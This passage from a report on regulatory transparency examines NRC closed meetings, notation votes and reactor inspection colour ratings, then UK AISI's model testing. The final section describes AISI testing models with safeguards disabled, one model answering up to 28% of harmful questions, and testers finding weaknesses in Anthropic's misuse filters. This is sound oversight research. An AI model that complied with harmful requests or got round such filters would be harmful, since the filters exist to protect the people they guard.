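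The Commission can close a meeting only if a majority of all its members vote to do so, with each vote recorded and no proxies. Within a day, the Secretary must post the votes, a written explanation and a list of everyone expected to attend. The General Counsel must certify that an exemption applies. The NRC keeps a full transcript or recording, or detailed minutes if it closed the meeting under Exemption 10, for at least two years, and publishes the parts that no exemption covers. It also reports to Congress each year how many meetings it held open and closed, and its reasons for closing them.

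If commissioners quietly reached an agreement at a closed meeting, there would be a record that a judge could read, even if the public could not.

### A closed meeting in March 2026

On March 4, 2026, the commissioners voted 5–0 to meet without a week's notice, and they met in private at 1 p.m. that day. The notice, in the NRC's *Sunshine Act Meetings* (2026), reached the Federal Register at 11:15 a.m. It gives the subject as "Discussion of Adjudicatory Matter" and cites Exemption 10, but does not name the case. Anyone may ask the Commission to reconsider closing a meeting, but the petition must arrive before the meeting starts, so an objector had a few hours at most.

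The secrecy is easy to defend, since the commissioners act as an appeals court in an adjudication, and judges also deliberate in private and then publish a decision. The short notice is harder to justify, because the public could not learn what made the matter urgent.

The NRC held few open meetings that spring. Its February 20 schedule, covering the next six weeks, listed only one meeting, a closed briefing on international activities. The agency later added several open sessions, but the commissioners used them to announce votes they had already cast.

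### Common Cause and the budget

The strictest reading of the Sunshine Act came from a dispute over the NRC's budget meetings. In July 1980 the NRC announced open meetings on its next budget request. When a representative of Common Cause, which campaigns for open government, arrived at the first, the three commissioners present voted to close the whole series. They made an exception for two members of the public, including a delegate to Girls' Nation, a civics programme for teenagers, who had been chosen to chair its mock NRC.

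Common Cause sued and won, and a district judge barred the NRC from closing "similar" meetings. In July 1981 the commissioners opened the staff's budget briefings but closed the meeting at which they decided the budget figures. The judge held them in contempt. That October they closed part of another meeting, on how to appeal cuts proposed by the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office.

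In *Common Cause v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1982), the D.C. Circuit ruled on all three disputes. It threw out the injunction and the contempt finding because the word "similar" in the injunction was too vague to obey, but it sided with Common Cause on the law. FOIA lets an agency withhold its internal deliberations, but Congress deliberately left that exemption out of the Sunshine Act, even though several agencies had asked for it.

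The NRC had relied mainly on Exemption 9, arguing that publicity would frustrate its budget request. The judges considered Congress's examples for that exemption, which were an export embargo, a merger, bargaining with a union and the purchase of land. In each, a private party could use early knowledge to the government's disadvantage. Open budget talks, by contrast, would only affect political decisions by the president and OMB, and deprive the NRC of what the court called its strategies of "item-shifting, exaggeration, and fall-back positions". The court read the transcripts of both 1981 meetings, found nothing exempt and ordered the NRC to release them in full.

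The ruling made the agency justify secrecy in budget talks item by item, though a particular item, such as a plan to cancel a private contract, might still qualify for a closed meeting. The NRC's list of exempt situations, in the eCFR's *Closed meetings*, still includes "proposals to be given to other agencies", which fits awkwardly with the court's reasoning.

### What counts as a meeting

The NRC had more success with the definition of a meeting. Its 1977 rule counted any discussion of agency business by three or more commissioners as a meeting, however informal. In 1984 the Supreme Court took a narrower view in *FCC v. ITT World Communications*, a case about telecommunications regulators who had attended conferences abroad. It held that the Act covers discussions that "effectively predetermine official actions". The phrase about reasonably firm positions also comes from that decision.

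The NRC copied that language into its own rule in 1985. Press and public-interest groups objected, and the agency kept following the old rule until 1999, even though the American Bar Association had endorsed the new definition in 1987. When the NRC began applying the new definition, it listed topics that three or more commissioners could now discuss in private, including how well the agency was functioning, its successes and failures, and its relations with industry.

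The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, asked the same appeals court, the D.C. Circuit, to strike the rule down. In *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2000), Judge Merrick Garland wrote that NRDC's arguments "would give us some pause" if the court were free to decide for itself. A formal discussion of the agency's failures does look like official business, but the NRC had adopted the Supreme Court's definition word for word, which a lower court could not overrule.

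NRDC had also asked the court to make the NRC keep full records of these private discussions, because without them nobody could check whether a discussion had become a meeting under the Sunshine Act. The court refused, because judges may not add procedures that Congress left out. The NRC had promised only to record the date, subject and participants of scheduled discussions for six months, and to give notice before it stopped doing so. It assured Congress and the court that it would discuss specific pending matters, such as a licence or a reactor restart, only in Sunshine Act meetings.

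*Petition to force open meetings for Nuclear Regulatory Commission fails* (2000), in the press-freedom magazine The News Media & The Law, reports that one of the first private discussions was about hurricane preparedness. NRDC doubted that commissioners could discuss the subject without forming a view. The NRC answered that its critics had misunderstood the choice, because under the old rule commissioners had not held these talks at all, in public or in private.

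That may be true, but it doesn't answer NRDC's second complaint. A court can inspect the transcript of a meeting closed under the Act, but the commissioners need not keep any record of a discussion they decide is not a meeting, and they benefit from that decision.

### Votes on paper

Most of the Commission's decisions need no meeting of either kind. The staff write a paper with a recommendation, known as a SECY paper after the Office of the Secretary, which distributes it. In 2008 the NRC called such papers and the commissioners' own memoranda its "primary decision-making tools". Each commissioner signs and returns a vote sheet, normally within ten business days. The Secretary then writes a memorandum telling the staff what the majority decided. The Sunshine Act does not apply to this procedure, called notation voting, because the commissioners do not deliberate together.

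Rules and adjudications need an extra step because they bind people outside the agency. The commissioners vote on paper and then declare their votes in a public "affirmation" session. They announced their decision on a construction permit for the Kemmerer reactor in Wyoming this way on the morning of March 4, 2026, a few hours before the closed meeting. The NRC had again given less than a week's notice. The anti-nuclear group Beyond Nuclear accurately described an earlier session in the title *NRC Commissioners to reveal votes on Nuke Waste Con Game*, since people who attend an affirmation learn the result but hear no argument.

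The NRC publishes many SECY papers in ADAMS and lists its voting records on a web page. One entry in the NRC's *Commission Voting Records (CVR) for 2024 Commission Papers*, on an international review of the agency's work, gives February 11, 2025 as the date of Commissioner Christopher Hanson's vote and November 18 as the date of the full record. A signed vote can show more than a meeting would, since commissioners often add their reasons. But the record normally comes out after the decision, so readers can criticise the decision but not influence it.

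### Meetings below the Commission

The Sunshine Act does not cover the staff, who make most decisions about individual reactors. The NRC opens many staff meetings with licensees as a matter of policy. It aims to announce them about ten days ahead, and the public can ask questions at some. FirstEnergy presented its offer on Davis-Besse at one of these meetings. The Act did not cover the private staff votes that followed, because no commissioner took part. It also did not cover the staff's briefing of the commissioners' assistants on November 30, 2001.

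The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of independent engineers and scientists that dates from the 1950s, gives outsiders a better view of technical arguments. It reviews important licence applications and safety questions, usually in public, and publishes its letters to the Commission. Its members can question the staff and the applicant in the same room, so outsiders can hear which points worry the experts and how the company replies. To close a session, the NRC must issue a written determination citing a Sunshine Act exemption.

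### Does openness move the discussion elsewhere?

The main criticism of the Act is that it has stopped commissioners from talking to each other as a group. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, made this criticism in *Improvements in the Administration of the Government in the Sunshine Act* (1984). It found that agency members had become reluctant to discuss important matters in public. In some agencies they had turned to one-to-one conversations, messages carried by their staff, and written votes. ACUS thought this weakened the members as a group and strengthened the agency's staff and chairman.

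This would be a serious side effect for efforts to prevent capture, because five equals who must persuade each other are harder to win over than one chairman. A favour agreed between two people also leaves less evidence than one that five people have argued about.

In 1995 twelve serving and former commissioners from several agencies repeated the complaint and asked for a change in the law. Jane Kirtley, who then ran the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, replied that the problem was the commissioners' unwillingness to comply. An ACUS committee proposed a trial of five to seven years as a compromise. Commissioners could meet privately if they published a detailed summary within five days. In exchange, they would stop using notation votes on important matters and hold regular open meetings where people could raise what had been discussed in private. Congress closed ACUS soon afterwards,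 and nobody ran the trial.

After ACUS reopened, Bull's *Government in the Sunshine Act* (2014) reported a survey of 32 agencies. Fourteen of them settled more than three-quarters of their business by notation. Officials still complained about the Act but said they could generally do their work under it. Three-member agencies have the most reason to complain, because any two members make a quorum. Sapper's *How A Badly Drafted Sunshine Act Hobbles a Federal Agency* makes the case for one of them, the tribunal that hears disputes over workplace-safety citations. The NRC does not have this problem, because its quorum stays at three even when some of its five seats are empty.

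The evidence is thin and consists mainly of what officials told interviewers. ACUS admitted in 1984 that there was no accepted way to measure whether decisions had improved or worsened. The 2014 survey counted matters without accounting for their importance, so a high share of written votes may include many routine matters.

The critics also fail to distinguish written votes from private conversations. In the model of exposure given earlier, a signed vote that the agency publishes will almost certainly leave a trace, while a conversation between two commissioners almost certainly won't. Bull's recommendation that agencies publish summaries of what they decide by notation vote would take little effort and help most of them, but the NRC already does more than that. No NRC rule covers one-to-one talks between commissioners, and it is hard to imagine one that would work.

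### Japan's broadcast meetings

Before the Fukushima disaster of March 2011, Japan's nuclear safety agency belonged to the economy ministry, which also promoted nuclear power. In 2012, an investigation commission set up by parliament concluded that the operators had captured their regulators. Parliament replaced the agency that year with the Nuclear Regulation Authority, an independent body with five members.

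Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority broadcasts its members' meetings online and posts the papers. It also broadcasts many of the review meetings at which its examiners question power companies, whereas US law lets the NRC decide whether to open such meetings. When members or staff meet a company outside these meetings, at least two officials should attend and publish a summary. The Japanese rules thus cover contacts with companies as well as discussion among members, and the regulatory failure at Davis-Besse occurred in the NRC's contacts with the company.

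Open meetings did not stop Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority from preparing for them in private. In January 2020 the Mainichi newspaper reported that the Authority's members and senior staff had met privately in December 2018 to consider two ways of dealing with new estimates of volcanic ash at Kansai Electric's reactors. Only one option appeared at the public meeting six days later. The Authority denied that it had decided anything in private, but it had no minutes to support that.

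A second dispute arose in December 2022, when the Citizens' Nuclear Information Center, an anti-nuclear group, revealed that the Authority's staff had held a series of unrecorded meetings with economy ministry officials about letting reactors run for more than 60 years. The disclosure rule covered companies but not the ministry. The Authority later extended it to ministries that promote nuclear power.

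In February 2023 Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority approved longer reactor lifetimes by four votes to one in a public session. The geologist Akira Ishiwatari explained why he was voting against, so viewers saw a real disagreement, which an American affirmation session seldom shows. The session did not show how far the staff and the industry ministry had settled the proposal beforehand.

### The White House and the Commission

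In May 2025, President Trump ordered the NRC to rewrite all its regulations (Executive Order 14300, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission*). The agency was to propose new rules within nine months and finish them within eighteen, working with the Office of Management and Budget and a team from the Department of Government Efficiency, the administration's cost-cutting office. He also ordered the NRC to streamline public hearings and reduce the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards to the minimum the law requires. The committee was to concentrate on "truly novel or noteworthy" licensing issues.

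The order did not amend the Sunshine Act or close any meeting. But the committee's sessions are among the few places where outsiders can hear engineers dispute an application, and the staff and the applicant settle between themselves every issue the committee no longer reviews. The argument for narrowing its reviews is that expert time is scarce and the committee was using it on familiar designs.

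Nuclear News' *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline* (2026) reported in March that the agency expected to have published 21 proposed rules by July as part of the rewriting, and was on course to meet its November 23 deadline. Each proposal gets a public comment period, so the NRC was inviting more comment than usual but giving readers less time for each rule.

Another order, from February 2025, sends the rules of independent agencies to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), the part of OMB that had long reviewed other agencies' rules. OIRA judges whether a rule is significant and reviews it before the NRC proposes it and again before it becomes final. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) Tracker for Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2026) reports an average review of 66 days and an average public comment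 period of 30 days. Review took 211 days for a proposed rule on fusion machines and 11 days for one on designs already approved by the Energy or War Department.

The adoption of Part 53, the NRC's new licensing framework for advanced reactors, shows how limited an open meeting can be. The White House Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) received the final rule on February 20, 2026 and finished its review on March 18. A week later the commissioners affirmed the rule in a session that the public could listen to by telephone but not speak in. They had voted that day to waive the usual notice. The NRC's notice reached the Federal Register at 4:15 p.m., 45 minutes after the session was due to start.

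The 1993 order that governs OIRA's reviews requires the office to log meetings with outsiders and requires agencies, once a rule is published, to identify changes made at OIRA's suggestion. But the Sunshine Act does not apply to OIRA, because it has a single head, so its discussions with the NRC's staff need not be public. If the commissioners met to discuss how to answer OIRA, the *Common Cause* ruling would make it hard to close the meeting merely because publicity might affect the White House's decision. They can avoid holding a meeting by answering through their staff or voting on paper.

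On June 13, 2025, three weeks after signing Executive Order 14300, Trump dismissed Hanson, a Democrat who had chaired the Commission under President Biden. Hanson said the president had given no cause. The law that created the NRC allows a president to remove a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance in office. The White House said the president had the right to remove people who exercised his executive authority.

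The dismissal changes how published votes work as a check on capture. Signed votes let outsiders hold each commissioner to account, on the assumption that a commissioner can dissent and keep the job. If the president can dismiss members at will, he can use the same votes to find out who disagreed with him, and a cautious commissioner may settle objections in conversation before voting. The public record does not show whether this has happened. The 5–0 votes in the March 2026 notices concerned only how much warning to give.

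## Published inspection findings

NRC inspectors decide far more of what the agency concludes about a reactor than the commissioners do. They judge, for example, whether a pump failure was the licensee's fault and whether the lapse belongs in a public report. Since April 2000 they have worked under the Reactor Oversight Process, in which the NRC gives each published finding one of four colours and uses the colours to decide how closely to watch the plant. Anyone can look up a plant's colours, but in 2026 the NRC decided to cut routine inspection hours by more than a third and to record fewer small problems.

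### How a deficiency becomes a colour

The NRC keeps at least two resident inspectors at every operating power reactor. They watch the control room, check equipment and read the licensee's own records of problems. Specialists from four regional offices also inspect areas such as engineering and radiation protection. Inspectors who spend years beside the same plant staff can easily come to share their views, so the NRC measures each year whether resident inspectors get enough varied experience to stay objective. In *Summary of Reactor Oversight Process Self-Assessment Activities in Calendar Year 2025*, NRC branch chief Aird (2026) reported red ratings for that measure, for completing planned inspections and for issuing reports. Aird blamed the government shutdown in late 2025 and expected the ratings to recover in 2026.

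Inspections cover seven areas, which the NRC calls cornerstones: events that could start an accident, the equipment that would respond, the barriers that contain radioactive material, emergency planning, radiation doses to workers, releases to the public, and security. Each licensee also reports figures every quarter, such as its number of unplanned shutdowns, and the NRC posts them with their own colour ratings. According to the NRC's *ROP Framework*, the agency publishes its inspection reports but has withheld details of security findings under a 2004 policy.

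The older system graded plants in a few broad categories. King (2026), the NRC's executive director for operations and most senior staff official, recalls in *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* that people saw it as inconsistent, highly subjective and lacking transparency. The new process looks at 24 areas. The Union of Concerned Scientists, though a frequent critic of the agency, rated it above the older system in *Nuclear Power Safety Report Cards*.

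An inspector who finds a problem first asks whether the licensee did something wrong. If a pump broke because the licensee never wrote a proper maintenance procedure, the NRC's *Significance Determination Process* (2026), the manual chapter on colours, treats the missing procedure as the deficiency and the pump's failure as evidence of how much it mattered. If nobody at the plant was at fault, the failure gets no colour, however dangerous it was, and the NRC has to deal with it another way. If there is a deficiency, the inspector then decides whether it is more than minor. If so, it becomes a finding. A minor deficiency gets no colour, but the licensee must still correct it.

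For most reactor faults, the colour depends on how much the fault raises the chance of core damage, an accident in which the fuel overheats and starts to break down. Analysts estimate the plant's yearly chance of such an accident with and without the fault, then take the difference.

| Colour | Added chance of core damage per year | Significance |
|---|---|---|
| Green | up to 1 in a million | very low |
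| White | above 1 in a million, up to 1 in 100,000 | low |
| Yellow | above 1 in 100,000, up to 1 in 10,000 | moderate |
| Red | above 1 in 10,000 | high |

The limits on the chance of a large early release of radioactive material are ten times stricter. Emergency planning, security and some other areas have their own criteria, and the NRC has a qualitative method for cases where numerical limits are unsuitable.

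### How a licensee can contest a colour

Most findings are green and go straight into the inspection report. If a finding looks more serious, a board of NRC staff usually meets to agree on what the licensee did wrong and how to analyse the finding. The board's chair then tells the licensee's senior managers that more analysis is coming, and handles all further contact with them about the case. A panel of NRC managers reviews the analysis and chooses a preliminary colour, which the NRC announces in the inspection report or a separate letter.

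The licensee can reply in writing on the docket or argue its case at a public meeting called a regulatory conference. The panel then sets the final colour, and the NRC aims to finish within 255 days of identifying the problem. A licensee that still disagrees may appeal. The chapter provides no appeal for anyone else, so a neighbour who thinks a colour is too mild can only complain.

After the preliminary letter, an outsider can compare the preliminary colour with the final one and read what the licensee argued in between. Much less is available about the earlier steps. If the staff propose white and the panel decides on green, that decision is final and the inspection report presents the finding as green. Its readers may never learn that anybody proposed white. A licensee therefore does best to win the argument before the preliminary letter, whether it relies on evidence or connections.

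### What the colours trigger

The NRC uses the findings and the quarterly figures to place each plant in one of five columns in a table called the action matrix. NRC's *Operating Reactor Assessment Program* (2026) names the columns licensee response, regulatory response, degraded performance, multiple or repetitive degraded cornerstone, and unacceptable performance. A plant with only green results stays in the first column and gets only the standard inspections. One white finding moves it to the second, and one yellow finding makes the whole cornerstone "degraded". As a plant moves to the right, its extra inspections get larger and more senior officials become involved, and the NRC can eventually order it to shut down.

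Before 2000 the NRC relied more on fines, which often arrived long after the violation and cost far less than the repairs. It now generally reserves them for offences such as deliberately misreporting information or punishing workers who raise safety concerns.

A regional office that wants to treat a plant more gently or more harshly than its column in the matrix calls for needs approval from the executive director for operations, who must tell the commissioners. Each year the NRC sends every licensee a public assessment letter, issues press releases and invites the public to discuss the results.

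### A dispute over 27 days

Suppose that a fault in a backup pump raises the chance of core damage by 1 in 10,000 per year for as long as it lasts. The colour then depends on what the NRC calls the exposure time, the period in which the pump could not do its job:

added risk = (1 ÷ 10,000) × (days ÷ 365).

The fault adds a risk of about 8.2 in a million over 30 days, which makes the finding white, and about 0.82 in a million over 3 days, which makes it green. The finding turns white after a little more than three and a half days and yellow after 36 and a half.

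Suppose the pump passed its test on June 1 and failed the next one on July 1. If mechanics reassembled it wrongly after the first test, it was useless for 30 days. The licensee's engineers may argue that a bearing seized on June 28, when somebody briefly ran the pump, so the fault lasted only three days. When nobody can tell when a fault began, NRC analysts commonly count half the time since the last successful test. Here that gives 15 days, or 4.1 in a million, which is still white. Repair time also counts, so if the licensee proved the three days but took another day to fix the pump, the total would be four days, or 1.1 in a million, and the finding would be white again.

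So the date on which a bearing seized may decide whether a plant gets an extra inspection or only routine oversight. If the case reaches the preliminary stage, the NRC's estimate and the licensee's reply are normally on the docket, and a reader can ask what evidence supports June 28 and check how the NRC counted the days in a similar case at another plant. The 1 in 10,000 figure is much harder to check because it comes from a computer model of the plant with many assumptions about equipment and operators. The licensee may also ask the NRC to withhold some of the evidence as a trade secret.

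### What the findings revealed about the regulator

Published findings let outsiders check the inspectors' work. For *Nuclear Power* (2013), GAO staff analysed the NRC's data on findings, violations and inspection hours, visited five plants and interviewed officials and industry representatives. The NRC's four regions issued roughly similar numbers of serious findings but very different numbers of low-level ones. The region with the fewest reactors and inspection hours had the most low-level findings, so extra hours could not explain the gap. Donn (2013), in *Uneven Enforcement Suspected at Nuclear Plants*, reported for the Associated Press that the West had more than two and a half times as many low-level violations per reactor as the Southeast between 2000 and 2012.

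These figures do not show which region was wrong. Inspectors in the Southeast may have gone easy on the plants, or those in the West may have written up trivial problems. The plants may also have differed. The NRC knew about the differences but had not fully analysed their causes, and it agreed to do so when the GAO asked. It gave staff from all four regions the same test cases, and its December 2014 report confirmed that the regions applied some of the guidance differently. Training followed in 2015. King says that the gap between regions had peaked in 2013 and that the training was one of many reasons it shrank.

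The GAO also asked the NRC to make it easier for the public to follow a finding and its resolution. The NRC redesigned its websites and added a "Contact Us" form, among other things, and the GAO recorded the recommendation as implemented.

In *Flexing Muscle* (2005), Sanford Gordon and Catherine Hafer argued that companies spend money on politics partly to show regulators that they are willing to fight. Their model predicts, first, that large spenders comply less with the rules than small ones but are monitored less, because the regulator expects them to fight. Second, it predicts that companies with publicly visible problems cut their political spending. Gordon and Hafer tested the model using NRC inspections of 63 privately operated nuclear plants and the political spending of the plants' parent companies. They found strong evidence for the first prediction and qualified support for the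 second.

The companies chose how much to spend, so another difference between them may explain part of the pattern. The study is still the closest thing to direct evidence of accommodation in nuclear inspections, and it points to a weakness in the colour ratings. A plant may have few findings because it is well run or because the NRC spent little time inspecting it. Readers also need to know the inspection hours to tell which.

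King's paper also allows a comparison between green findings that come to light on their own, for example when equipment fails, and those recorded only because an inspector noticed something. Findings that came to light on their own fell by between a quarter and a half over about 20 years. Findings that depended on an inspector fell much more steeply between 2015 and 2020, then rose more sharply until 2024. King attributes the 2020 low and the later rise to the pandemic and the recovery from it, and says that how inspectors interpreted the threshold for minor problems also affected the numbers. A fall in the number of findings is therefore weak evidence that plants became safer.

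### What publication does to firms

Publicity can also make firms behave better even if it has no effect on the regulator. The best evidence comes from workplace safety. In 2009 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) began issuing press releases about inspections that led to large penalties, generally $40,000 or more. Matthew Johnson's *Regulation by Shaming* (2020) studies their effects. Workplaces fined just under $40,000 were much like those fined just over it, but OSHA was far less likely to issue a press release about them. Johnson could therefore compare what happened next at nearby workplaces in the same sector as each group.

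After OSHA issued a press release about violations at one workplace, others in the same sector within five kilometres had 73% fewer violations and fewer injuries. Johnson estimated that OSHA would need 210 more inspections to achieve the same improvement. Employers seemed to fear trouble from their workers most.

Johnson measured how firms reacted to penalties that OSHA had already decided, so the results don't show whether inspectors became stricter or more honest. The study also looked at short press releases written for local news, and an inspection report that sits in ADAMS until somebody looks for it may have a much smaller effect. Nuclear operators may also have less to learn from each other's bad publicity than small employers do, because they already share safety lessons, partly through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, whose plant ratings are confidential.

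### Trivial findings, contested colours and dropped questions

Critics complain that inspectors spend their time on paperwork. GAO's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, a 2006 review of five years of results from all 103 plants then operating, found that about 97% of more than 4,000 findings had the lowest significance. The procedure that covers how well licensees find and fix their own problems produced the most findings, 972 in ten years, of which only 12 were white. According to NRC's *Summary of the Staff's Evaluation of the Proposed More-than-Minor (MTM) Screening Criteria*, inspectors have given plants green findings for omitting an assumption from a calculation, even if the equipment worked. A failure that disables the same equipment can also be green, so the public learns little from the colour.

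The engineer David Lochbaum of the Union of Concerned Scientists told the Associated Press, in a story carried by CBS News, that tolerating minor problems sets the stage for major ones. Marzano (2026) writes in *Commissioner Marzano's Vote on SECY-26-0014* that most engineering inspection findings are green because inspectors look for equipment that is close to failing, and equipment that has not failed yet adds little risk. By that reasoning, a large number of green findings may mean that inspectors are catching problems before equipment fails.

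Licensees also have good reason to contest the colour of a finding. A white finding brings extra inspections, and spending a few months of engineers' time on a challenge may cost less. Such disputes favour the side with more staff and better knowledge of the plant, much as in Wagner's account of information capture. But when a licensee must argue on the docket, everyone can at least see its arguments. The manual also lets the panel decide on the best available information if the licensee does not supply more within a reasonable time, so licensees should not be able to benefit from delay indefinitely.

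Inspectors may respond by avoiding disputes, which is harder to fix because it leaves so little record. The NRC has a formal process for dropping a question when it is unclear whether a requirement applies, finding out would take a lot of work, and the issue would be of very low significance. This is a sensible use of scarce time, but it also gives inspectors an easy way to avoid a dispute with a stubborn licensee. The process applied to doubts about a plant's licence until May 2025, when the NRC extended it to also cover doubts about the plant's design, the regulations and the licensee's own standards. In 2026 the NRC instructed staff to consider using it throughout an inspection. The same changes added templates for recording these cases, so a careful reader can at least learn that an inspector raised a question and dropped it.

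### Fewer hours and fewer recorded problems

Congress told the NRC in the ADVANCE Act of 2024 to look for improvements in its inspections, and President Trump's order of May 2025 told it to reduce unnecessary burdens. The agency began in July 2025 by telling inspectors to examine the minimum number of items each procedure allowed instead of the usual average. King's paper of February 6, 2026, proposed much larger changes, which together would cut routine inspection at a typical site by 38%, from 2,018 hours a year to 1,245. Inspection hours would fall from 1,145 to 797 for reactor safety, from 144 to 63 for emergency planning and from 287 to 149 for security.

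The staff based their case on 25 years of improvement. The yearly number of events that could have led to core damage had fallen by about 60%, and emergency shutdowns had roughly halved. Since 2015, findings above green had averaged about 70% fewer per year than before. King admitted that shutdowns had risen slightly in recent years and that no formula could turn these trends into a number of inspection hours. The paper also listed drawbacks, including that inspectors might miss hidden faults and take longer to notice when a plant was declining. *Commissioner Crowell's Comments on SECY-26-0014* called King's comparison of the 2,165 hours in 2000 with the recent 2,012 somewhat misleading, because it suggested little had changed when hours had peaked near 2,400 between 2007 and 2012 and had been falling since.

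The second part of the proposal matters more for public scrutiny. A deficiency now generally counts as more than minor only if it had an actual impact, such as an unplanned shutdown or equipment that could not do its job. A loss of safety margin that leaves equipment working is normally minor. The staff argued that the old questions, such as whether a problem could lead to a more serious one, led inspectors to guess and produced different answers in different regions. This is a fair reply to the GAO's findings, and fewer trivial inspection findings might make the important ones easier to notice.

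But Crowell pointed out that some deficiencies that used to appear in inspection reports will now appear only in the licensee's own files. The staff tried to soften this by adding a list to public reports, which gives the licensee's document number and a brief description of each noteworthy problem the inspection found, but the document itself stays with the licensee. An inspector who wants to go beyond the criteria, for example because a minor problem keeps coming back, needs agreement from headquarters. *NRC Calibrates Performance Deficiency Screening Under the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026), a summary of the new rules by the law firm Morgan Lewis, explains that staff who disagree about a screening result must hold a review board and get a division director's approval. These requirements discourage favours and eccentric judgements by inspectors, but they also add work for anyone who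 thinks a problem deserves a worse rating.

The sign-off sheet for King's paper marks the NRC's Midwestern regional office as not concurring. The NRC kept a staff member's written objection to the new criteria out of the public version, but some of its substance came out when Crowell described a dissenting staff view in a published vote. According to that view, the new criteria, combined with the loss of a team inspection, would leave the NRC less able to catch problems before they grew. That inspection checks whether a licensee finds and fixes its own faults, which matters more when fewer faults appear in public reports.

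The commissioners approved the changes with amendments on March 25, 2026. *Staff Requirements* (Herrera, 2026) records that they kept the team inspection the staff had wanted to drop, but only every three years. *Problem Identification and Resolution (PI&R) and Engineering Inspection Procedure Changes* (Obadina and Siwy) describes a new team of two people instead of four, with one subject to review instead of four. The commissioners also moved the 175-hour engineering inspection from every year to every three years. The staff had cited the annual inspection as one of four reasons the cuts would not weaken oversight, and Crowell and Marzano had both wanted to keep it. If nothing else changed, these two amendments would bring the yearly total to about 1,163 hours, 42% below the old level. The NRC's news release put the cut at 38%, and NRC chairman Ho Nieh said the changes "right-size our oversight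 program".

In April 2026 the commissioners also agreed to let licensees run their own security drills by 2028, with the NRC only observing, as Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026) reported. The new screening rules for findings took effect in May. In August NRC's *Change Notice 26-036* (2026) changed the ratings for radioactive releases and dropped the reference to keeping doses as low as reasonably achievable, a principle the Energy Department had already removed from its own orders.

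The record gives some support for suspecting capture. The Nuclear Energy Institute wrote to the NRC about inspection reform at least three times between October 2024 and July 2025, and its executives discussed the screening criteria with staff at a public meeting that October, according to Benney's *Summary of the Reactor Oversight Process Rebaselining Public Meeting*. The staff had planned to revise the quarterly performance figures but dropped the idea after industry representatives said that the NRC already had access to the plant data it needed. Crowell called this a missed opportunity. But Congress and the president had both told the agency to act, and in *Commissioner Weaver's Comments on SECY-26-0014*, Weaver approved the changes as a clear response to them. The record shows that the industry asked for lighter inspection and got it, but not whether the NRC would have done much the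 same without being asked.

It will also be harder to tell whether the changes did harm. The number of green findings should fall after May 2026 even if the plants are no safer, so the new totals won't be directly comparable with the old ones. Crowell wanted the staff to explain by the end of 2026 which indicators would show a loss of effectiveness, but the commissioners' decision did not include that request. The staff's main review is due in December 2028.

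## What the UK AI Security Institute publishes and withholds

The NRC publishes its reactor inspection reports whether or not the inspectors found anything, while AISI decides after each test whether to publish. In 2024 AISI withheld the names of the first models it reported on, but by 2026 it was publicly criticising named models. Outsiders still cannot see how it chooses which tests to report.

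### From agreement to test

AISI's access to models began with a voluntary political agreement. At an AI summit in November 2023, companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta agreed that governments could test their new models before and after release, according to Out-Law News' *AI safety risk testing regime agreed at safety summit*. UK AISI announced in February 2024 that it had begun testing models before release. That spring, Politico reported that neither OpenAI nor Meta had yet let it test their next models. These statements could both be true, but because nobody had published the agreement's detailed terms, the public could not tell what each company had promised or whether any of them was late.

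*Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which AISI published in October 2024, describes its testing procedure. AISI wants developers to provide a version of the model that does not refuse harmful requests, and to let the institute switch off safeguards and train the model further. It also wants to talk to the company's own testers and see their results. Automated tests come first and take a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting. If the results are worrying, staff examine the model by hand, and a big jump in ability can lead to several weeks of work by outside experts. AISI called this procedure an ideal that it had not yet reached.

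Because time is short before a release, AISI prepares before it receives the model. It writes down the tests, the scoring and the kind of headline statements it expects to make, and approves a draft of the report. It gives each company and each pre-deployment test a code name, and limits access to the work to staff who need it. It aims to report its findings to the developer before the model comes out.

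In that account AISI explained what it needs from developers and what it tells them, but not whether a developer may read a draft report, ask for changes, or delay or prevent publication. These are the points where AISI could most easily accommodate a developer without the public knowing.

Private feedback is also useful. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes giving both bodies several early versions of the filters that stop people misusing its Claude models. Government testers found weaknesses before and after release, and Anthropic used their findings to strengthen the filters. Publishing the weaknesses before Anthropic had dealt with them would have been foolish. But a developer could use the same private conversations to argue for a milder report.

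Anyone can ask for AISI's correspondence under the UK's Freedom of Information Act 2000, because AISI is part of a government department. Officials can refuse if disclosure would breach a confidence or harm commercial interests or national security, and these exemptions cover much of what AISI and a developer would write to each other. As in America, a requester must also know what to ask for. This is harder with AISI than with the NRC, whose docket numbers help the public find files, because AISI uses code names to keep outsiders from recognising a test.

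### From colours to names

AISI set out its publication policy in *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (February 2024). It would keep the details of its methods confidential to prevent anyone from manipulating the tests. It aimed to publish "a select portion of our evaluation results" and would restrict proprietary, sensitive and security-related information. AISI also said that it would not declare any system safe and was not responsible for a company's decision to release one.

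UK AISI's *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI* reported the first substantial results that May. Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* (2024) pointed out that they came out in the same week as an AI summit in Seoul that the British government was co-hosting. AISI had tested five models that were already on sale and called them Red, Purple, Green, Blue and Yellow. Without any attempt to trick it, the Green model complied with up to 28% of a private set of harmful questions. AISI gave each developer the detailed findings on its own model, so Green's maker knew about the problem, but a company choosing between the five models could not find out which one to avoid. In October AISI said its published results covered four models, and outsiders could not tell whether it had miscounted or left one out on purpose.

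Developers sometimes disclosed more than AISI did. In June 2024 Anthropic said that AISI had tested a nearly final version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and shared the results with its American counterpart. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a post on a forum about AI and philanthropy, suggested that AISI had received only the shallowest access, because Anthropic would otherwise have mentioned it. The guess was reasonable, but nobody outside AISI and Anthropic could check it.

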